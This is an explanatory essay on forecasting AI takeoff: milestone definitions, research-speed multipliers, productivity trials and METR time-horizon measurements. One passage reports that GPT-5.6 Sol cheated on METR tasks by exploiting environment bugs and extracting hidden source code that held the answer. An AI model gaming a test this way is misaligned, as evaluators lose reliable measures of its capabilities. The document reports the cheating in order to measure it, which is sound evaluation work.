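In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier models with the AI Futures Model and changed the milestones. The main starting milestone is now the automated coder, AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff using 5% of the company's computing power. With this AI and no human programmers, a company from the time of publication would get as much programming done as it would with its human programmers and no AI.

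The change in milestone from superhuman coder to automated coder is larger than the group suggests when it says only that the efficiency requirement is weaker. An AI counts as a superhuman coder only if the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has researchers, so the same AI could pass at a company with plenty of chips and fail at one with few. An automated coder also needs computing power, but it only has to match the human staff.

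The superhuman AI researcher also no longer has to be 30 times as fast and as numerous. In the new version, it must be an automated coder and do as well as a company whose researchers are all as skilled as its best one, using 1% of that company's computing power. The comparison covers what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The model tracks research taste separately from programming. Once programming takes little effort, the shortage of computing power for experiments limits the benefit of additional programming, and choosing better experiments becomes the main source of progress.

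The group now measures the superintelligent AI researcher's skill in standard deviations instead of doublings. If the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median one, the AI must be six above the best human, or nine above the median. If skill is normally distributed, about one person in nine billion billion would be that skilled. The definition is exact, but nobody could test whether an AI meets it by comparing the AI with real people.

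The December model also adds top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs at a time with half of the country's AI computing power, but it doesn't have to do them all at once.

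Superintelligence must do the same 95% of jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. The AI Futures Project takes this median from a hypothetical population in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the profession. Otherwise, the bar would be different for small, highly selective professions than for large ones.

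With median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the closest version of the previous model. Most of that difference came from modelling corrections, including accounting for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. Its median takeoff was also slower, although 38% of its simulations were at least as fast as the previous model's median. After adjusting for factors the model left out, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three.

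The table shows the two forecasters' personal medians for the start of takeoff.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

An automated coder is easier to build than a superhuman coder, so the change of milestone makes the delay in the second row look smaller than it was. The date in the third row is similar to the original forecast but is for an easier milestone, so it is not a return to that forecast.

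Part of the change in April 2026 came from a lower estimate of what an automated coder requires. The model forecast the milestone from time horizons, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures for programming and research tasks. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced this to one-year tasks because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

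Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at Kokotajlo's estimate of the current pace, four months per doubling. So even if AI progress had gone exactly as he expected, the lower requirement would have brought his date forward by up to about half a year. He kept the same definition of an automated coder but changed his estimate of the measurement that corresponds to it.

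METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the AI Futures Project's model for relying on time horizons. One of that model's 33 parameters controls whether each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last, and changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that time horizons had serious weaknesses for predicting this milestone. Nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did.

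The group therefore added forecasts from AI company revenue and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the added part, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

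If the current uplift were only 1.2, the same calculation would give a date almost a year later. If an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 32, the full model's median figure, the date would move by less than four months. Uplift is a better guide than time horizons in one respect, because the date depends much less on exactly where the milestone lies. The three methods gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project found this mildly encouraging, but warned that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

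The August forecasts were slightly earlier than those from April, but they were also more clearly defined. The group had never settled whether its dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate delays. It now forecasts what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. It also added to its model the time needed to train a new AI after finding a better algorithm, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

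### When is a programmer replaceable?

The 2026 updates describe the automated coder as AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. This is easier to understand than the original December definition, but it could give a different date for the milestone. The December definition compares AI with human programmers in a company at the time of publication, while the newer one seems to concern a company at the time of the choice. By 2028, AI might have written most of a company's code, and its engineers might have had little recent practice working without AI. The company might then prefer to keep the AI even if that AI could not have replaced the staff of 2025.

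Neither version requires a company to dismiss anyone. Even if AI alone is more productive than people alone, the two together might be more productive still. A company with an automated coder could therefore still be hiring engineers, and employment figures would not be enough to determine whether it had reached the milestone.

### The economy or one company

Davidson's interval and the AI Futures Project's can start and end at different times, even within a single forecast. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2028 and 100% in January 2031, while a company gets an automated coder in January 2029 and superintelligence in July 2031. Takeoff lasts three years by Davidson's measure and two and a half by the AI Futures Project's, and the two intervals overlap for two years. If the company instead got superintelligence in 2035, the AI Futures Project's interval would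 be several years longer and Davidson's would not change.

| | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | World economy | Leading AI company |
| Start depends on | A fifth of tasks, by pay | The whole job of programming |
| End depends on | Nearly every task, at professional level | Nearly every remote job, far above the best human |
| Supply of chips | Enough to replace everyone | A fixed share of the company's or country's supply |
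| Who could observe the start | Researchers with a large sample of tasks | Company staff |

Davidson's start point is defined by a share of tasks, so AI can reach it by doing the easiest fifth. The automated coder has to cover the whole range of programming, because a project with no human programmers would get stuck on any essential task that AI couldn't do. The date of the automated coder can therefore depend on a single skill that AI is slow to learn. For example, AI might do 95% of a company's programming for years while the company still needs people to notice when a large system has been badly designed.

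METR's simpler model combines the two approaches by measuring the share of AI research tasks that are automated, and its milestone is 99%. Leaving out the last 1% stops a few unusual tasks from delaying the date indefinitely. TED-AI allows a similar exception for 5% of remote jobs. Davidson's end point allows fewer exceptions, so his takeoff could seem to last for years because of a small amount of work that hardly affected anything else.

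A company could test for an automated coder by giving the same projects to a team of AI systems and a team of people working without AI. That would be expensive, and short projects might not reveal problems that appear only after months of work. The company would have the staff, AI systems and records of past projects to draw on, but outsiders would have to rely on whatever it chose to publish. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* warns that judging whether automation milestones have been met could be messy and slow, and that public evidence could arrive late if companies did not release their most powerful systems.

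## Multipliers on the pace of AI research

AI can speed up AI research well before it can replace a company's programmers. The progress multiplier measures that speed-up, so it can describe any stage of a takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of a leading AI company, one that uses AI to improve its algorithms and one that is not allowed to. Neither version is allowed to add much computing power. If the version without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

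The forecast for *AI 2027* puts the multiplier at 5 when the superhuman coder arrives, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. These figures apply only to software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI.

### Four kinds of speed-up

A claim that AI makes research "five times faster" could refer to coding, research labour, algorithmic progress or AI progress as a whole, and these speedups can differ widely. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up a company's programming about a hundredfold. Algorithmic progress would be only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to decide what to test and wait for experiments to run. AI progress as a whole would be about three times as fast, because about half of it comes from growth in computing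 power, which better programming does little to speed up.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains much of the drop from 100 to 5. When steps follow one another, the steps that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. Suppose 60% of research work becomes ten times faster and the rest stays the same. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 46 (40 + 6), so research is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the 60% took no time, research would be only 2.5 times as fast.

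The drop from 5 to 3 requires a different calculation, because computing power and algorithms improve at the same time. If each contributes half of AI progress and algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast, AI progress becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as fast. Amdahl's law would give 1.8, but it would apply only if better algorithms had to wait for new chips.

Algorithmic progress speeds up by less than the increase in research labour, because the researchers have to share the same computers. The forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland started from an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, which the forecasters lowered to 40% for leading AI companies. If everyone at a company worked 30 times as fast, they would have a thirtieth as much computing power per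 hour of thought. The forecasters calculated that each hour would then be 22% as productive, so progress would be about 7 times as fast rather than 30. Their formula gives 26% and a multiplier of nearly 8, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in a poll of six people.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead weight each research input by its share of spending, assuming that companies divide their budgets efficiently. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, 10% more labour gives about 3% more research effort. If the same relationship held for larger changes, 70% more labour would give 19% more effort. If algorithms then improved 19% faster, overall AI progress would be only about 10% faster. The same company could therefore have a multiplier of 1.7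 on labour and 1.1 on AI progress.

AI progress may speed up for some capabilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, because the results are easy to check, while a shortage of data limits its ability to do other work.

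### Choosing a baseline

Every multiplier compares the actual rate of progress with a baseline rate, and the choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Suppose a company makes 6 units of algorithmic progress in 2028. Its staff would have made 2 units that year without AI and 2.4 with the AI of 2025. In 2025 the company made 3 units with the same AI, because easier ideas were still available. The multiplier is 3 relative to no AI, 2.5 relative to the AI of 2025 and 2 relative to the company's past pace. The first two measure AI's contribution, and the third measures how much progress has sped up.

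Kokotajlo and Lifland use a baseline close to no AI, in which researchers get no help from AI released after 2024 but may still run experiments on newer models or generate training data with them. They also fix the human workforce at the size it would have reached if the fictional company in *AI 2027* had kept growing at its historical rate. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by laying off people whom AI had made redundant, because the baseline would have hardly anyone left to do research.

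They call these rules inelegant and ask for better ones. The comparison also fails if AI makes discoveries that people could never have made. No number of weeks of human research would then equal a week with AI, so the multiplier would be infinite.

A multiplier also depends on the period it covers. If research goes ten times as fast for two months of a year and at its normal pace for the rest, the peak multiplier is 10 but the average for the year is 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely because AI will probably help with some parts of training a model much more than others.

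For example, suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power. Every year AI makes the second step ten times as efficient, while the first stays the same. The computing power needed for training falls from 100 units to 55 in the first year, to 50.5 in the second and to 50.05 in the third. If researchers used to reduce it by a quarter each year, progress is about twice as fast as before in the first year and less than a third as fast in the second. A rule that takes effect when the pace of progress doubles should therefore specify how long the doubling has to last.

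### Converting research into calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the multiplier to convert their estimates of human research time into calendar time. They estimate that people working without AI would need 19 years of research to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one.

The 19 years are based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption that people need ten years of research to build AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to build a superhuman AI researcher. The extra five years increase the total by half. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next step as twice as big, so the total has to increase by half twice more, from 15 years to almost 34, which adds about 19 years.

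At a constant multiplier of 25, 19 years of research takes about nine months. But AI would improve along the way, so Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise from 25 to 250. They say that it rises exponentially "over time", which seems to mean by a constant percentage each week. In that case the step takes 2.3 months. If the multiplier instead rises by a constant percentage with each unit of research completed, the time is

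*T = (H/m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)*

where *H* is the human research time and *m₁* and *m₂* are the first and last multipliers. This gives 3.6 months. It is longer because the AI has to do half of the research before its multiplier reaches 79, the midpoint in percentage terms, and that half takes about three-quarters of the time.

The table applies both rules to all three steps. The human research time for the first step is the median after including a 15% chance that no further research is needed.

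| Step | Human research, years | Multiplier | Years if it stays at its first value | Years if it rises with calendar time | Years if it rises with research done | Published median, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 to 25 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
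| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The published medians fit the second rule, in which the multiplier rises as more research is done. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the human research in the middle step goes up to 380 years, which is about six calendar years under this rule. They give the upper end as 56 calendar years in one place, but this is probably a misprint, since their table of dates is also consistent with roughly six.

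Although the conversion is exact, its inputs are guesses. If people needed ten years instead of five to get from the median researcher to a superhuman one, the next gap would take 60 years of human research instead of 19, and crossing it with AI speeding up the work would take about 11 months.

The multipliers are just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. Multiplying the separate benefits they could think of gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two methods based mostly on small surveys gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. If they had kept 417 and the tenfold increase after it, the middle step would have taken less than a week.

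One of those surveys suggests why the first method gave such a high figure. It asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster AI progress would be if the company had 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their direct answers averaged a multiplier of about 5. When they instead estimated each benefit separately, multiplying each person's estimates together gave an average of 14.

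### The Amdahl's law objection

Multipliers in the thousands seem to conflict with Amdahl's law. The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* points out that AI research includes many kinds of work, such as cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. If tasks that make up 1% of the work stayed at human speed, the multiplier could not exceed 100. For it to reach 2,000, those tasks could make up no more than 0.05% of the work.

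Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that AI can compensate for a slow task by choosing better experiments. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, and AI makes the choice instantly but doesn't speed up the other half. Amdahl's law gives a multiplier of 2. If the AI's experiments are also five times as informative, progress is ten times as fast.

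The critic thought this worked only for some bottlenecks. For example, if nobody can tell whether a model is getting better at a subjective task, good experiments elsewhere won't help much. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, and AI may acquire it only after it can carry out experiments.

In the discussion under the post, a reader made the stronger reply that each milestone describes the AI's weakest necessary skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the best human researcher's whole job 30 times as fast, so it cannot work at human speed on any essential task. If 1% of the work were only 30 times as fast and the rest took no time, the multiplier could reach 3,000. One of the forecasters agreed, and the critic accepted that the objection had come mostly from misunderstanding the milestones.

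The reply only moves the disagreement to another part of the forecast. If one research skill is unusually hard to automate, people will need more research to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Doubling that gap from 3.4 years to 6.8 would double the calendar time from about four months to eight. Amdahl's law still applies in full to AI that has not reached any of the milestones. A faster researcher also doesn't make an experiment run faster, so a shortage of computing power could keep the multiplier low even after AI had automated all the labour.

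The reader who replied still thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human research times somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel, because halving every multiplier and every research time leaves the dates unchanged. Two forecasters can therefore predict the same dates while disagreeing about how much AI speeds up research.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers measure smaller parts of the speed-up because they can't run the same leading AI company both with and without AI. METR (2026) compared two trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

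In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is a multiplier of about 0.84 on coding speed. The developers' estimates of AI's effect were too favourable by about 40 percentage points.

The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. These results correspond to multipliers of 1.22 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals include a multiplier of 1, which would mean no effect.

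METR considers the second set of results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial showed. Such trials will become harder to run as AI improves, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from it will be the first to drop out.

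Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on people's own judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in one day instead of ten has worked ten times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only two days of her usual work, she has doubled the value of her day.

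The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 depending on the question. On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group.

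Company records offer a third kind of evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are batches of code that a developer submits for others to check and merge. The study compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

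Output rose by only about 12% when developers first adopted AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The estimated gain was 1.5 times with strict controls for the calendar month, and reached 2 times only after about nine months of use. Additional working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and the company came to rely heavily on automated review.

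These figures come from logs rather than self-reports, but the developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound rather than as typical of the industry. The gain was largest in newer codebases and very small in old ones.

By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. If people had done the remaining 10% at their old pace, output would have risen tenfold, but it only doubled. The speed-up can be smaller than AI's share of the work suggests, because people may spend their time checking the AI's work and AI may take over the easiest tasks first. It can also be larger. If people led every research project while AI made each step much faster, the share led by AI would be zero, but the multiplier could still be high.

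The share of computing power that a company devotes to AI assistants is even less informative. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could mean an increase from 0.05% to 5%, and it measures the computing power OpenAI used rather than the work that resulted.

Some of the highest figures come from staff at Anthropic, who reported a productivity multiplier of 1.25 with one model in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The AI Futures Project uses this increase to help estimate how fast coding uplift is growing. The part of the multiplier that AI adds, which is the amount above 1, rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Because the newer model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, the group adjusted the doubling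 time to 3.5 months, still shorter than the five months in Kokotajlo's forecast.

The two surveys are not closely comparable. The first figure is a median from a survey focused on heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a poll that METR says covered 130 people. The AI Futures Project accepts that the staff probably overestimate their gains but argues that the trend would be sound if the bias had stayed the same. That holds if the staff always exaggerate the added part by the same proportion. If they instead always overstated the multiplier by 0.2, the added part would have grown from 0.05 to 2.8, and the unadjusted doubling time would be only 1.2 months.

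| Source | What the multiplier applies to | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Speed on coding tasks | 0.84 | Randomised trial |
| METR, late 2025 | Speed on coding tasks | 1.04 for new participants, 1.22 for returning ones | Randomised trial that METR considers unreliable |
| He and colleagues, 2024–2026 | Pull requests per developer | 1.5 to 2 | Company records, not randomised |
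| METR, early 2026 | Speed of work | 3 | Self-reported |
| METR, early 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 | Self-reported |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Productivity | 4 | Self-reported |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Speed of coding at AI companies | 2 | Personal estimate |
| Ryan Greenblatt, before August 2026 | AI research labour | 1.7 | Private estimate cited by the AI Futures Project |

None of these figures measures algorithmic progress, so none is a progress multiplier as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would still be self-reported, but they would help to estimate how much extra progress a gain in labour produces.

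### Fast progress and accelerating progress

A high multiplier does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. If AI made research five times as fast but further improvements in AI never raised that multiplier, research would be much faster with no feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical model, where higher research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Progress can also become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

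Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for the acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that it continues even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, both roughly tripling each year. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if a 6.5-point increase makes research at least 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

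They estimate that each point currently raises research productivity by about 9%, so 6.5 points make research only about 1.8 times as productive. This is below the threshold, but they think the gain per point has been rising. The estimate is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it is too high if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them.

The threshold is no more certain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. That is one of several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and another is tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and AI has already passed it.

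## The choice of quantity to measure

Whether AI capability is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. The table shows a hypothetical AI system whose time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, rises from 10 hours to 80 hours in four years.

| Year | Time horizon, hours | Rise in hours | Doublings since 2026 | Rise in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | | 0 | |
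| 2027 | 20 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2028 | 35 | 15 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| 2029 | 55 | 20 | 2.46 | 0.65 |
| 2030 | 80 | 25 | 3.00 | 0.54 |

The yearly rises get bigger when measured in hours but smaller on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, so progress is accelerating by the first measure and slowing by the second. An analyst could also make progress look linear by grading the five results from 1 to 5, so that the grade goes up by one every year.

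An analyst can straighten any curve that never stops rising in the same way, by labelling each level with the date on which AI reached it. This works even if the curve goes to infinity, as the hyperbola *y* from the first section does in year eight. The relabelled score 1 − 1/*y* rises by an eighth every year and reaches 1 in year eight.

Relabelling capability levels doesn't change the dates or order of events. The system in the table passes 50 hours between its 2028 and 2029 results on every scale. Davidson's interval from 20% to 100% of tasks therefore doesn't depend on how anyone labels the levels in between. The progress multiplier doesn't depend on the labels either, since it compares how long a company needs to reach the same level with and without AI. Doubling times, the size of a discontinuity, and any claim that capability is growing exponentially do depend on the labels.

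### Five scales

| Quantity | What one unit means | Where the scale ends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | One percentage point on a particular test | 0% and 100% | Any ability the test doesn't need |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | No maximum | Speed, price and specialised skills |
| METR's time horizon | An hour of a skilled person's work | No maximum in principle, about 16 hours for the suite METR used until late 2026 | Messy or collaborative work, and most work outside software |
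| Effective compute | One unit of computation with the algorithms of a chosen year | No maximum | Training data, and what the AI can do |
| Cognitive labour | The work of one human professional | No maximum, or 100% for a share of tasks | Work that no number of people could do |

Benchmark scores are the easiest measure to understand, but they tend to stop being useful quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI learns to handle unfamiliar, abstract environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Whether progress accelerated depends on how these scores are compared. In percentage points, the best score rose about three times as fast after July, by about 24 points a month instead of about 7. But if the score is a success rate, the ratio of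 successes to failures roughly tripled every month in both periods, so progress by that measure did not accelerate.

The Epoch index stayed close to its trend over the same period. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 or 15. The two results are compatible because steady progress can leave a benchmark's scores near zero for years, while the test is much too hard for the models, and then raise them through most of the range in a few months.

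Astra's score also depended on its harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with one that rival developers cannot use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher score, along with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to measure how much better future models are.

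### What an index point means

The Epoch index avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks, Epoch AI lists 41, into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function *σ(x)* = 1/(1 + *e^(−x)*) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*. Many models have taken several of the same tests, which lets the researchers estimate every *C* and *D* together.

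The data do not determine the index's zero or the size of its unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at any level, but warns that other things people care about may not increase linearly with the index.

Even that modest claim comes from the assumed curve. Suppose the researchers had defined capability as *K = e^C* and difficulty as *L = e^D*. The formula would then be

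*score = K^α / (K^α + L^α)*

and it would predict exactly the same scores. At the frontier, *C* has been rising by about 0.55 a year, so *K* has been growing by about 70% a year. Steady progress in *C* is exponential progress in *K*, and no benchmark result could show which of the two is the real capability.

Changes in the slope of *C* may still be informative. Ho and colleagues found that *C* rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. The rate increased by a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 their method requires to detect an acceleration. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence can then confirm or rule out.

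The index also depends on choices unrelated to AI progress. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its weight. New results can shift the scores of old models, and a model that is excellent in one narrow field can score poorly overall.

Another choice is which models to include, because the public frontier can stay near its trend while one company's internal progress speeds up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. Based partly on Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased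 models rule out that interpretation.

### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI's results:

*success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is Epoch's formula with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty of a task from human working time, whereas Epoch infers it from AI models' scores.

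Epoch's index and METR's time horizon usually agree fairly well. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the index rose by about 6 points, which implies a horizon 2.3 times as long, but METR's estimates rose from 3 hours 34 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, a factor of 3.4.

That ratio is inexact because GPT-5's figure comes from January 2026, before METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction, made on 3 March, lowered those horizons by up to 20%. If it lowered GPT-5's by the full 20%, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 4.2 times as long as GPT-5's.

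A few tasks may explain most of the disagreement with the index. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, only about twice GPT-5's. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects that they suit the model's strengths.

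A model's measured time horizon can fall when it succeeds at more tasks. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, with its other results unchanged. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became much steeper, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Both are therefore worth checking when judging whether the horizon is accelerating.

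The longest tasks provide the weakest evidence. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None took more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed how unreliable such measures could be. It often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

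| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Better measurement would not entirely settle which figure to use, because that depends partly on the purpose of the measure. A company deciding whether to give Sol a week's work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about AI escaping control might want the measure to include the ability to find and exploit such bugs.

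METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is only slightly shorter than the earlier figure of four months, and METR also changed the tasks, so the difference is poor evidence of acceleration.

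For the update, METR also tested models on work that needs more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hours of human work are a clear unit, but tasks that take people the same time, such as an hour of programming and an hour of choosing a research direction, are evidently not equally hard for AI.

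Horizons vary just as much between other kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. Horizons also depend on test conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that when models must answer without first writing out their reasoning, the horizon is about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5 and has been doubling roughly every year.

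In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. These findings are a good reason not to apply METR's hours to a whole job, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of improvement, because staff may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the progress.

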